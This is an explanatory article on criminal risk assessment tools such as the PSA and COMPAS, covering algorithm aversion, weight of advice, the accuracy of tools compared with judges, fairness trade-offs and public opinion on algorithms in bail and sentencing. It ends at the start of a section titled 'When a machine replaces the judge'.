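# Algorithm aversion and trust in criminal risk assessment tools

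## What is a criminal risk assessment, and how is trust in one measured?

A criminal risk assessment is an estimate of how likely a person accused or convicted of a crime is to miss a court date or to offend again. Judges have always made such estimates, mostly in their heads. A risk assessment tool calculates the estimate statistically from recorded facts about the defendant, such as age and earlier convictions. Courts in many places, especially in the United States, now give the tool's result to the decision-maker.

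A risk assessment can influence decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Soon after an arrest, a judge or magistrate decides whether the defendant may go home until trial and on what conditions, such as money bail. After a conviction, the trial judge chooses a sentence, considering both the seriousness of the offence and the chance of a new one. Parole boards later decide whether a prisoner may leave before the sentence ends.

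At each of these points the tool advises and a human decides. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on these tools, that judges and tools use different information. The tool has only what is in the record. A judge can also see remorse or a gang tattoo, which may be informative, and can be swayed by demeanour or fatigue, which are mostly uninformative. Judges may also care about deterrence or retribution, which no forecast measures. So a judge who departs from the tool's advice may distrust the forecast, or may accept it but give weight to other goals.

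### From a defendant's record to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a nine-factor point score that many US jurisdictions use before trial. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a US philanthropy, developed it. According to the foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), researchers searched 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions for the factors that best predicted misconduct before trial. The nine factors do not include race, ethnicity or geography.

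Suppose police arrest a man of 24 for shoplifting. He already has a charge pending, he has one conviction for a misdemeanour (a lesser offence), and he missed a court date last year. He has no convictions for felonies or violence and has never been sentenced to jail or prison. The points below follow Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from the initiative that supports courts in using the tool. A dash means that the fact does not affect that prediction.

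| Recorded fact | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 24 | – | 0 | – |
| Current charge not violent | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No felony conviction | – | 0 | – |
| No violent conviction | – | 0 | 0 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| No older missed court date | 0 | – | – |
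| No earlier sentence to incarceration | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | **4** | **5** | **2** |
| **Result** | **4 on a scale of 1 to 6** | **4 on a scale of 1 to 6** | **no violence flag** |

A clerk could do this calculation by hand. The conversion from points to scores is coarse (5 and 6 points for a new arrest both become a 4), but a small difference in the facts can still change a score. If the man were 22, he would get 2 more points and his new-arrest score would be 5.

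A score of 4 is not a probability, and it may sound worse than it is. The *Sample Release Matrix* from California's Superior Court of Calaveras County and the Calaveras County Probation Department lists a percentage beside every score. According to the matrix, a person with this man's scores is 73% likely to appear in court and 68% likely to stay free of arrest. Those percentages may not hold elsewhere. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* warns that a jurisdiction new to the PSA cannot know its own rates until it has used the tool and analysed the results.

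The judge's recommendation comes from a second document, the release conditions matrix, in which local officials match pairs of scores with conditions of release. The Calaveras matrix puts the shoplifter at Level 1, the lowest, where he gets reminders of his court dates and whatever conditions the statute requires of everyone. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* puts the same pair of scores at Risk Level IV of five, which means intensive supervision, with two meetings and two phone contacts a month. The whole difference comes from local policy, since the scores are calculated the same way in both places; the initiative's *PSA Core Requirements* (2022) forbid users to alter the factors, the points or the scaling.

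Matrices also differ in which decisions they cover. The top level in New Orleans calls for a detention hearing, whereas the initiative's *Responsible Use of the PSA* says a matrix should recommend neither detention nor money bail. Under the Montana Legislature's *Montana Pretrial Release Guide* (2022), the judge decides whether to detain the defendant before consulting the matrix for release conditions, and may deviate from it. Researchers call a departure from the tool's recommendation an override. With the PSA, a judge who overrides the recommendation rejects a local policy but may fully agree with the forecast.

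COMPAS, a commercial US tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10, is better known than the PSA but much less open. Its maker, Equivant, publishes little about the formula, and the defendant in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis* challenged this secrecy. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, attempts to reconstruct the formula suggest that it is close to a linear model, in which each fact adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The PSA's points appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how much each factor raises the odds of an outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers.

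Most tools in use are of this older kind. Machine learning, in which a computer searches for the formula that best fits the data, is rare in criminal risk assessment. The two reviewers could identify only one deployed case, at the Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole, which used a random forest, a method that pools the predictions of many decision trees. In research on trust, experimenters often tell participants that an "algorithm" or an "AI" has assessed a defendant, and the participants may imagine something that has little in common with a sum of nine entries. Presentation varies in real courts too. Kentucky uses a version of the PSA that reports risk levels such as low, moderate and high, according to a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019).

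### Aversion, appreciation and automation bias

Algorithm aversion means giving less trust or weight to an algorithm than to a human whose judgment is no better. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite tendency, in which people give the same advice more weight when they believe it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when there is good reason not to. A judge would show this bias by relying on a low risk score even after the prosecutor had demonstrated that the record behind it was incomplete.

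Researchers disagree about what counts as algorithm aversion. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) collected two dozen published definitions in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*. Some scholars use the term only where the algorithm is recognisably the better option, while others apply it to a basic disapproval of algorithms, whether or not the algorithm is superior.

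Filiz and colleagues take the strict view and add that the person must know the algorithm is better. In their experiment, they told German students that an algorithm would succeed at a task 70% of the time and a human expert 60% of the time, and paid them €4 for a success. Choosing the expert therefore cost a student 40 cents on average, and the researchers counted every such choice as aversion. One of the six scenarios was the evaluation of criminal case files. Students rejected the algorithm more often in scenarios with more serious consequences.

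Judges rarely know how their accuracy compares with a risk tool's, and whether the tools forecast better than judges is disputed. Much judicial resistance therefore does not yet meet the strict definition of aversion. Under the loose definition, a defence lawyer who thinks it wrong in principle to jail people on a statistical forecast counts as averse, although the objection has nothing to do with accuracy. A court can learn very little from a study that reports "aversion" without specifying which definition it uses.

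*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the general public with cadets at the US military academy at West Point, and coded any rejection of correct advice from an algorithm as algorithm aversion. The rates were almost equal, at 45.1% for the public and 44.4% for the cadets, although the cadets were less prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept incorrect advice from a machine. A group can therefore be better at resisting bad advice without being better at taking good advice. A weakness of this coding is that someone who rejects correct advice from a machine might reject it just as often from a colleague.

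### What happens after people see an algorithm err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) popularized the term "algorithm aversion" in *Algorithm Aversion*, which reports five studies, none of them about crime. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory played the role of admissions officers and used real business students' application data to predict how well the students had done. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Participants read that the model was sophisticated and "put together by thoughtful analysts".

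The researchers split the participants at random into four groups:

- one saw the model's forecasts for 15 students, each followed by the true result;
- one made its own 15 forecasts and saw the true results;
- one did both;
- a control group skipped this stage.

Everyone then had ten more students to forecast, and earned a dollar for each forecast that counted and was within five percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they had to choose whether the model's forecasts or their own would count for all ten rounds. The algorithm in this design either replaces the person's judgment or has no effect on the payment, so it does not serve as an adviser.

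Human forecasters made 15–29% more error than the model in forecasts about the business students, and 90–97% more when ranking US states by number of departing air passengers. Across the five studies, 741 people watched both perform, and 610 of them saw the model outperform the human. Still, in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had watched the model bet on it less often than those who had not. Even among people who had seen it do better, the drop was statistically significant in three of the four.

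Seeing humans make mistakes reduced confidence much less than seeing the model make them. In the first study, confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale in the control group and 2.49 among people who had only watched the model. Confidence in one's own forecasts was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among people who had seen only their own errors, a difference that could be due to chance. Unrealistic expectations may partly explain the loss of confidence in the model. In the largest study, people with no experience of the task expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it placed 6. They also overestimated themselves, expecting about 17 and getting 2, but only the model lost people's confidence as a result.

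The result is a drop in trust after people see the algorithm work, but a majority may still back it. In the largest study, among participants who rated the model more likely than themselves to be perfect, 63% backed it without having seen it work and 55% after seeing it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) add in *Algorithm appreciation* that participants who had no performance data either preferred the model or were indifferent. They complain that later writers cite the original work as proof of a general distrust that it did not find.

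Participants in the experiment also got much more complete feedback than a judge does, because they saw every error the model made. A judge finds out when a released defendant fails to return, but never learns that a jailed defendant would have come back. If people turn away from an algorithm because they see its errors, a risk tool should lose more trust when it rates a defendant's risk too low than when it rates it too high.

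Dietvorst and colleagues had people bet on either a model's forecasts or a human's, and also asked how confident they were in each. Those who had watched the model were about equally confident in both, yet most of the time they bet on the human, a preference that a questionnaire alone would have missed. Reviewers of the field now distinguish stated trust, which is what people say about a tool in surveys and interviews, from behavioural trust, which is how far their own estimates or decisions move towards its advice. The meta-analysis *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, which pooled more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants according to MIT Sloan, classifies each result as an attitude or a behaviour.

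### Weight of advice

An all-or-nothing bet is a blunt measure of behavioural trust, and a judge with a risk score is in a different position, free to be influenced a little. Psychologists have a finer instrument for that. A participant makes an estimate, receives advice, and then makes a second estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the person travelled:

weight of advice = |second estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

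Suppose a judge puts a defendant's chance of missing court at 40%, then sees the tool's estimate of 70% and revises to 49%. The judge has moved 9 of the 30 points between the two original estimates, so the weight given to the tool's advice is 9 ÷ 30 = 0.3. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the judge adopted it fully.

People also usually give a weight of about 0.3 to advice of any sort. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. A low weight for a risk tool therefore doesn't prove that someone dislikes algorithms. Showing that requires knowing how much weight the same person would have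 given a human's advice.

To make that comparison, Logg and colleagues gave everyone in their experiments the same advice and changed only the label. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the figure of 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and guessed again. Some read that the figure was the average guess of earlier participants, and others read that "an algorithm ran calculations" on those guesses. Both statements were true because the algorithm only averaged the guesses. The mean weight of advice was 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human one.

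The gap held for forecasts of pop songs' chart positions (0.37 against 0.21) and for guesses about whom a stranger would find attractive (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average the researchers predicted algorithm aversion. The preference for the algorithm shrank when the alternative was the participant's own judgment. In an experiment using the air-passenger task from Dietvorst and colleagues, 88% of participants staked their bonus on the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves.

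Experts behaved differently. Logg and colleagues asked 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public to guess the weight in the photograph and forecast three events, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a given date. The public again gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, which made their forecasts less accurate than the public's among people who got algorithmic advice. This part of the study bears most directly on judges, who are also professionals with long practice at their own kind of forecast. The professionals resisted advice in general, so the result does not support the idea that experts single out algorithms.

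In a last experiment, with 671 people, the same result could count as appreciation or aversion, depending on the definition. Participants learned that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and that the algorithm drew on the guesses of 314 people. They gave the algorithm a weight of 0.34 and the single person 0.24, which counts as appreciation. But the most accurate policy would have been to average their own guess with the person's (a weight of 0.5) and to adopt the algorithm's figure outright (a weight of 1). By that standard, they underused the algorithm far more than the person. A scholar who defines aversion as failing to use a superior algorithm could therefore cite this result as evidence of aversion.

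Later work has not settled the debate. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effect sizes from two decades of experiments on consumers and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also concluded that this aversion depends heavily on context and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

Weight of advice also has limitations. When the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, even though the tool's agreement may make a judge more confident. Logg and colleagues had to ask about confidence separately. When the first estimate is close to the advice, small changes can produce large weights. A person who starts at 68%, hears 70% and moves to 72% has a weight of 2. The formula also uses absolute values, which hide the direction of the change. A judge who hears 70% and drops from 40% to 31% scores 0.3, the same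 as a judge who moves the same distance towards the advice. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* uses a version without absolute values, in which moving away from the advice gives a negative weight. Logg and colleagues reset every weight below 0 to 0 and every weight above 1 to 1.

Averages can also mislead. A mean of 0.3 could describe ten people who each moved three tenths of the way toward the advice, or three who adopted it fully and seven who ignored it. The second case is much more worrying for a court, because the tool would in effect decide the cases of three defendants in ten.

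The weight a person gives the tool's estimate also doesn't show whether they were right to move toward it. If the tool's estimate of 70% is based on a clerical error, any weight above 0 is too much. The ideal is calibrated reliance, which means following the tool when it is more likely to be right than one's own judgment, and not otherwise. To test for this, a researcher needs to know how the cases turned out.

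The measure is hardest to apply to judges at work. A judge who reads the score before forming a view leaves no first estimate to compare, and the ruling is a decision to release or detain rather than a percentage. Researchers studying real courts therefore tend to count how often judges agree with the recommendation and how often they override it. Agreement is weak evidence of trust, because the judge who sends the shoplifter home with a court reminder may have meant to do so before seeing any score.

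## When is distrust of a risk tool a mistake?

Distrust of a risk tool is a mistake only if the tool forecasts better than the person who would otherwise decide. Even a mediocre tool deserves some weight from a judge who forecasts worse. Researchers have measured the accuracy of the tools many times, but have found the accuracy of judges much harder to measure.

### How often are the tools right?

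The usual measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Ties aside, it is the chance that the tool gave a randomly chosen defendant who later reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who did not. A tool that scored people by coin flip would get 0.5, and a tool that always scored the reoffender higher would get 1.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a 2021 review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. Even at 0.73, a tool wrongly orders more than a quarter of pairs in which one person had the predicted outcome and the other did not. Another review, of nine sentencing tools, found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. The US news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS against public records, and its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that the tool's own maker has called AUCs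 of 0.70 or above satisfactory and 0.60 to 0.70 low to moderate.

The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. Halving all of a tool's percentages would make correct ones wrong but leave the AUC unchanged. Few studies report calibration, which is whether the stated risks match actual rates of reoffending, so that 30% of the people given a 30% risk reoffend. The share of correct yes-or-no forecasts is easier to understand but can mislead when the outcome is rare. If 5% of defendants reoffend, a forecast that nobody will is right 95% of the time.

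A judge may care more about how often a "high risk" label turns out wrong. ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of 7,214 people in Broward County, Florida, with their records. It treated medium and high scores together as higher risk and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The table scales its results to 1,000 people.

| Forecast | People flagged as higher risk | Flagged people who reoffended | Share of flags that were wrong |
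|---|---|---|---|
| Any new offence, ProPublica's data | 460 | 282 | 39% |
| Any new offence, with a corrected reoffending rate | 433 | 227 | 48% |
| A new violent offence | 308 | 60 | 80% |

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the journalists had included too many reoffenders in their dataset, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake barely changed the tool's error rates among reoffenders and among everyone else. The middle row combines those error rates with the corrected 36.2%, and at that rate nearly half of the flags are wrong.

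The flags are still informative. In ProPublica's data, 61% of flagged people reoffended, compared with 31% of those with low scores. For violence, the figures were 20% and 8%. A flag that identifies people at higher risk can be useful even when it is wrong about most of them, which is more likely when few people commit the predicted offense. A judge who jailed everyone flagged for violence in Broward County would have jailed four people who were not later arrested for violence for each one who was. Other tools do better by this measure. In one meta-analysis, 41% of people rated high risk for violence went on to offend violently, according to a summary from Palo Alto University.

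### Can an untrained person do as well?

In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid published the best-known evidence against COMPAS's accuracy. They recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County. Each description gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and numbers of earlier adult and juvenile offences. Participants predicted, without help from an algorithm, whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. On average they were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS on the same data.

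Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that Dressel and Farid also matched COMPAS's accuracy with a formula that used only age and number of earlier convictions, while COMPAS uses more than a hundred pieces of information. Taken at face value, these results would make distrust of COMPAS harmless, because if strangers on the internet can match the tool, an experienced judge presumably can too.

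That conclusion depends on the conditions of the experiment. Participants made 50 forecasts and learned after each one whether they had been right. The descriptions also contained little except the facts that best predict reoffending. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with 645 people and varied these conditions. They used the original data and three other datasets, gave only some participants feedback, and added ten more facts, such as employment and drinking problems, to some descriptions in two of the datasets. Here too, participants forecast without the tools, and the researchers compared their answers with the tools' afterwards.

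On the original data, participants were again about as accurate as COMPAS. They were right 64% of the time with feedback and 62% without it, against 65% for COMPAS. In the other three datasets, the tools were more accurate than the participants. The gap was widest for violent rearrest, which happened to 11% of the defendants. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, participants with feedback 83% and participants without it 60%. Participants overestimated how common violence was, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare it was.

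The 89% is weak evidence of skill, since a forecast of "no violence" for everybody would have scored about the same. A fairer test is whether the forecasts rank people who reoffend as riskier than those who don't. In one dataset, 9% of the people returned to prison, and a randomly chosen half of the dataset would include about half of them. When participants had the longer descriptions and no feedback, the half they considered riskiest included 58% of those who returned. The half ranked riskiest by the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), a widely used risk tool, included 74%. With the short descriptions, participants and tools ranked people about equally well. The extra facts in the longer descriptions helped a statistical model but hardly helped the participants.

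Judges work in conditions closer to those in which people did badly. They have long files, get little feedback, and often try to forecast rare events. They also have training that online participants lack, but neither experiment tested whether it helps. Scientific American reported that Dressel and Farid's side disputed the new results.

Evidence from other settings supports Lin and colleagues' findings. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) pooled 31 studies, with 45,673 judgments in all, that compared tools directly with people's unaided judgments. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better, even after the researchers accounted for weak studies. The belief that tools are more accurate used to have much less support than its popularity suggested. An earlier overview by Viljoen, Vargen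 and colleagues found that none of the existing reviews had compared the two directly, and that 89% of the studies behind those reviews had serious flaws.

### The problem of unseen outcomes

Court records have an advantage over experiments because they contain real decisions by real judges, but they show how a defendant behaved only if the judge released the defendant.

Suppose that 100 defendants have the same risk score. A judge releases 80 of them, and 16 of the 80, or one in five, miss court or commit an offence. How many of the 20 in jail would have done the same cannot be known from the records. If the rate were also one in five, the number would be 4, and the judge would have jailed 16 people unnecessarily. But the judge may have picked those 20 because of something outside the tool's data, such as a threat against a witness, and perhaps 12 of them would have offended. The judge's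 choices would then be much better than the one-in-five rate suggests.

Estimates of how many judges do worse than a risk tool can be very uncertain, because no one can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared 62 bail judges with a risk tool. The share of judges who did worse than the tool ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on whether they assumed that every jailed defendant would have behaved well or that every one would have behaved badly.

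Economists narrow the range by comparing judges who are assigned cases largely at random and therefore see similar defendants. If one judge releases 90% and another 70%, the lenient judge's cases show how many of the people the strict judge would have jailed come back to court. For defendants whom even the most lenient judge jails, researchers still have to extrapolate or try out different assumptions.

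### New York's bail judges

A team led by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg (2018) used this method on bail decisions in New York. They trained a machine-learning model on past cases and simulated what would have happened if the model had decided whom to release. No judge saw its forecasts. According to the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, the model would have reduced missed court dates by 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the city could have jailed 42% fewer people with no rise in missed court dates.

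The judges erred mostly with the riskiest defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the judges released people with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from all levels of risk rather than concentrating on dangerous cases. The current charge seems to have distracted the judges, who tended to release high-risk people facing minor charges and to treat low-risk people facing serious charges as dangerous.

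Part of the problem seems to be that judges are inconsistent. The researchers trained another model to imitate the judges' decisions, with no information about how defendants later behaved, and it did better than the judges. The model had copied their general policy without the variation from case to case, so much of that variation must have been noise.

Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the New York data with fewer assumptions about what the judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Handing only the decisions where such mistakes occur to an algorithm gave better results than leaving every decision to judges. Whether handing over all decisions also gave better results depended on how one weighs crime against detention.

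### What happens when judges overrule the tool?

Courts are unlikely to have anything like the New York model. Angelova and colleagues studied a point-based tool that judges used in a large mid-Atlantic city. Like the PSA, it turns recorded facts into scores from 1 to 6, but it also recommends release or detention. The judges were trained in the scoring system, could see every factor it used and were free to disagree. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

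A lenient judge will always see more misconduct than a strict one, so a simple comparison of misconduct rates would penalise leniency. To avoid this, the researchers compared a judge who released 83% of defendants with a rule that released the 83% with the lowest scores. If the judge differed from the tool only in being more lenient, the two misconduct rates would be the same, so any difference comes from whom the judge chose to release.

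On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had picked which cases to override at random.

The judges who beat the tool resembled their colleagues in age, politics and years of experience, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the tool about as often and in similar cases. They differed in their use of information that the tool leaves out. In a survey, they gave more weight than other judges to mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also relied too much on an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial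 release had been involved in serious violence, they became more likely to jail the low-risk defendants who came next.

This is the strongest evidence that distrust of a risk tool makes decisions less accurate, but it comes from an unusual courtroom. Judges there generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which took less than five minutes and usually had no prosecutor. A judge elsewhere who questions the defendant and listens to both sides would have more to add to the score, though also more chances to be misled. The tool was also well tested. The city had built it on local cases and updated it several times, and its forecasts were nearly as good as those of a machine-learning model like the one in New York.

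The PSA has done worse than judges in at least one comparison. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) studied judges who could choose between release on a signature, a small cash bond and a large one. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the PSA's recommendations were wrong more often than the decisions judges made alone, and in particular were more often harsh towards people who would not have reoffended. The fault may lie with the local release matrix rather than the scores, but a judge would still have been right to resist those recommendations.

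### Errors that fall unequally

Even an accurate tool's errors may harm one group more than another. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) made this charge against COMPAS in *Machine Bias*, after ProPublica analysed the Broward County scores. Among people who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had a low score, compared with 28% of black defendants.

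The developer, Northpointe (later renamed Equivant), replied in *Response to ProPublica* that these statistics ignored the different rates at which the two groups reoffend. It proposed testing instead whether a high score indicates the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. COMPAS roughly passes that test. In ProPublica's own tables, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with medium or high scores reoffended.

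Both sides had their sums right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why, with a formula that links the quantities in the dispute:

share of non-reoffenders flagged = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × c

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and c is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. If two groups have the same v and c but different values of p, the left-hand side must also differ. In Chouldechova's version of the Broward data, p was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The table shows the results for 1,000 people from each group if v and c are both 60%.

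| | Group with 51% reoffending | Group with 39% reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 510 | 390 |
| Non-reoffenders | 490 | 610 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 306 | 234 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 204 | 156 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| **Share of non-reoffenders flagged** | **42%** | **26%** |

A court could close the gap in the last row by requiring a higher score to flag someone from the first group. It would then miss more of that group's reoffenders and treat people with the same score differently depending on their race.

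Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version for probability estimates. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who reoffend, and equal average scores across groups for people who don't. All three can hold only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the forecasts are perfect. They can hold approximately only if the groups' reoffending rates are nearly equal or the forecasts are nearly perfect.

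The proof covers a judge's private estimates as much as a computer's, so it gives no reason to prefer the judge. Data are needed to determine whether judges spread their errors more evenly. In the New York simulation, the model could reduce either crime or detention while also reducing racial disparities. In the mid-Atlantic city, the few judges who were more accurate than the tool were also fairer.

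In every figure in this dispute, "reoffending" means arrest. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing, and a score that is equally accurate about arrests could still exaggerate black defendants' offending. Nobody can check this directly. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* had to simulate true offending because its data recorded only arrests. Missed court dates are a safer outcome to study because the court itself records who failed to appear.

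### When a judge has reason to depart from the score

A judge has good reason to distrust a tool if it has not been shown to predict accurately for local defendants, if its input is wrong, or if the judge knows something specific that predicts misconduct and that the tool leaves out, as the best judges in the mid-Atlantic city apparently did. Overriding the tool because of an impression, or because the current charge sounds alarming, usually makes the forecast worse. Judges cannot easily tell whether they are good or bad at overriding the tool, since years of experience did not distinguish the two groups.

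Judges who accept the same forecast can still make different decisions. The Calaveras table from the previous section gave the young shoplifter a 32% chance of a new arrest before trial. Suppose a judge thinks restricting someone who would have behaved is as bad as releasing someone who then offends. This judge should restrict only people whose risk is above 50%, and will release the shoplifter. If the second mistake is k times as bad as the first, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + k). Chouldechova cites estimates of k from 2.6 to more than 15. At 2.6 the threshold is 28%, so a judge who accepts that estimate will restrict the shoplifter.

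The law in the mid-Atlantic city required bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so Angelova and colleagues could treat a poor choice of which defendants to release as an error. Sentencing judges also consider retribution and deterrence, so a judge who sends a low-risk offender to prison for a serious crime may still agree with the tool's risk estimate.

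## Does the public accept algorithms in bail and sentencing?

Courts depend on people accepting their decisions. Legitimacy is the belief that a court has the right to decide and that people ought to obey it. Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how a court decides, regardless of the outcome, including whether people get a say and are treated with respect. Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, cite research showing that people who consider the process fair and the court legitimate are more likely to obey the law. A tool could therefore improve a judge's forecasts but still harm the court if the public thinks using it is wrong.

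### Opinion polls

In mid-2018 the Pew Research Center asked 4,594 American adults about a program that collects data about people who are up for parole, compares them with others convicted of crimes, and gives them a score that "helps decide" whether they leave prison. Of the respondents, 42% found this acceptable and 56% did not. *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* (Smith, 2018) reports that 50% thought the score would be fair to prisoners, though only 10% thought it would be very fair, and 49% thought it would work.

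Still, the parole score was the most acceptable of the four programs in the poll, just ahead of software that screens job applications (41%) and well ahead of software that analyses video interviews (32%) or scores consumers' finances (31%).

Pew also asked people for their reasons. Among those who objected to the parole score, 26% said every person or situation is different, and 25% said people can change or the program might have poor information. Only 9% mentioned bias or profiling, two years after ProPublica's articles on COMPAS. Another 12% objected to the lack of human involvement, although Pew had described a score that only helped someone decide. Among those who approved, 13% did so on the condition that the score was just one part of the decision. Some people on both sides seem to have been unsure how much power the score would have.

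Pew did not ask whether a parole board working without a score would be fair, so the poll can't show that people trust a score less than a board. Voters are also divided about human courts. The National Center for State Courts' *State of the State Courts* (2024) reports that 47% of 1,000 registered voters polled agreed that their state's courts provide equal justice to all, and 47% disagreed.

Nicholas Scurich and Daniel Krauss (2020) surveyed a representative sample of 420 Californians about a bill their state had passed. The bill would abolish money bail and have judges use a risk assessment algorithm to decide whom to release before trial. The algorithm would estimate the chances of a missed court date and a new offence, and the judge would decide whether the risk was too high. The survey used language from the bill. Palo Alto University's *Bail reform*, a summary of the study, reports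 that most respondents knew little about the change and that support was mixed.

Only 16% of the sample thought the algorithm would reduce racial and economic disparities. Nearly all the rest split about evenly between expecting no effect and expecting larger disparities, so the latter were a substantial minority of roughly two in five. According to the study's abstract, the sample expected an increase rather than a decrease, which suggests more widespread concern than these figures show.

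The survey also measured how much risk people would tolerate. The typical respondent would release a defendant with a 33% or lower chance of missing court or committing a new crime, and would detain one with a chance of 60% or more. The 60% threshold means that the typical respondent considered releasing someone who then misbehaved about two thirds as bad as jailing someone who would have behaved. The estimates that Chouldechova cites rank the two mistakes in the opposite order. One reason may be that Scurich and Krauss counted a missed court date as misbehaviour, which most people presumably mind less than a crime. Individual answers also varied widely.

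Under the Calaveras matrix, the young shoplifter has a 27% chance of missing court and a 32% chance of a new arrest. The chance of at least one of these happening is between 32% and 59%, depending on how much the two overlap. The typical Californian in the survey would not have jailed him, but might have hesitated to release him without conditions. People who are suspicious of the algorithm may therefore still want much the same outcome as a court that uses one.

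Newer polls measure attitudes to "AI" rather than to risk scores. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026. Of these, 26% would allow AI to assist with parole decisions, and fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision without human supervision. More people (34%) would allow it to assist with hiring. The survey also covered loans, college admission and medical priority, and for each of the five kinds of decision, between 45% and 54% wanted no AI at all.

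Pew's 42% and Rutgers' 26% are not comparable enough to show that acceptance has fallen. Pew described a score and how it works, while Rutgers asked about AI. By 2026 nearly three quarters of Americans had used a major AI tool, so many Rutgers respondents may have pictured a chatbot advising the parole board. Rutgers also recruited its respondents from online panels with quotas, a weaker method than random sampling.

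The Harris Poll's *Americans' Verdict* seems to contradict the other polls. In it, 43% of respondents agreed that they would prefer an AI judge to a human one in a potential court hearing, and more than half thought AI judges would be fairer in sentencing. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that fewer than 10% would let AI decide on parole. The wording probably explains much of the difference. Harris asked people whether they agreed with a one-sided statement, and some people agree with almost any statement, whereas Rutgers gave people the option of AI that only assists. Harris also asked whom the courts are biased against, which would have reminded people of human failings if that question came first. The Harris figure is therefore poor evidence that many people want AI judges, but it does suggest that dislike of the courts can make AI look better.

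Objections to AI in court also depend on what the AI is used for. In the 2024 poll of registered voters, between 63% and 71% supported courts using AI for transcription, translation, answering common questions and explaining legal jargon. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) cites representative surveys in Germany and the Netherlands that found low approval for AI in the legal system. In one German study of 71 uses of AI, respondents thought that using it to decide legal cases carried high risk and brought little benefit.

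### When a machine replaces the judge

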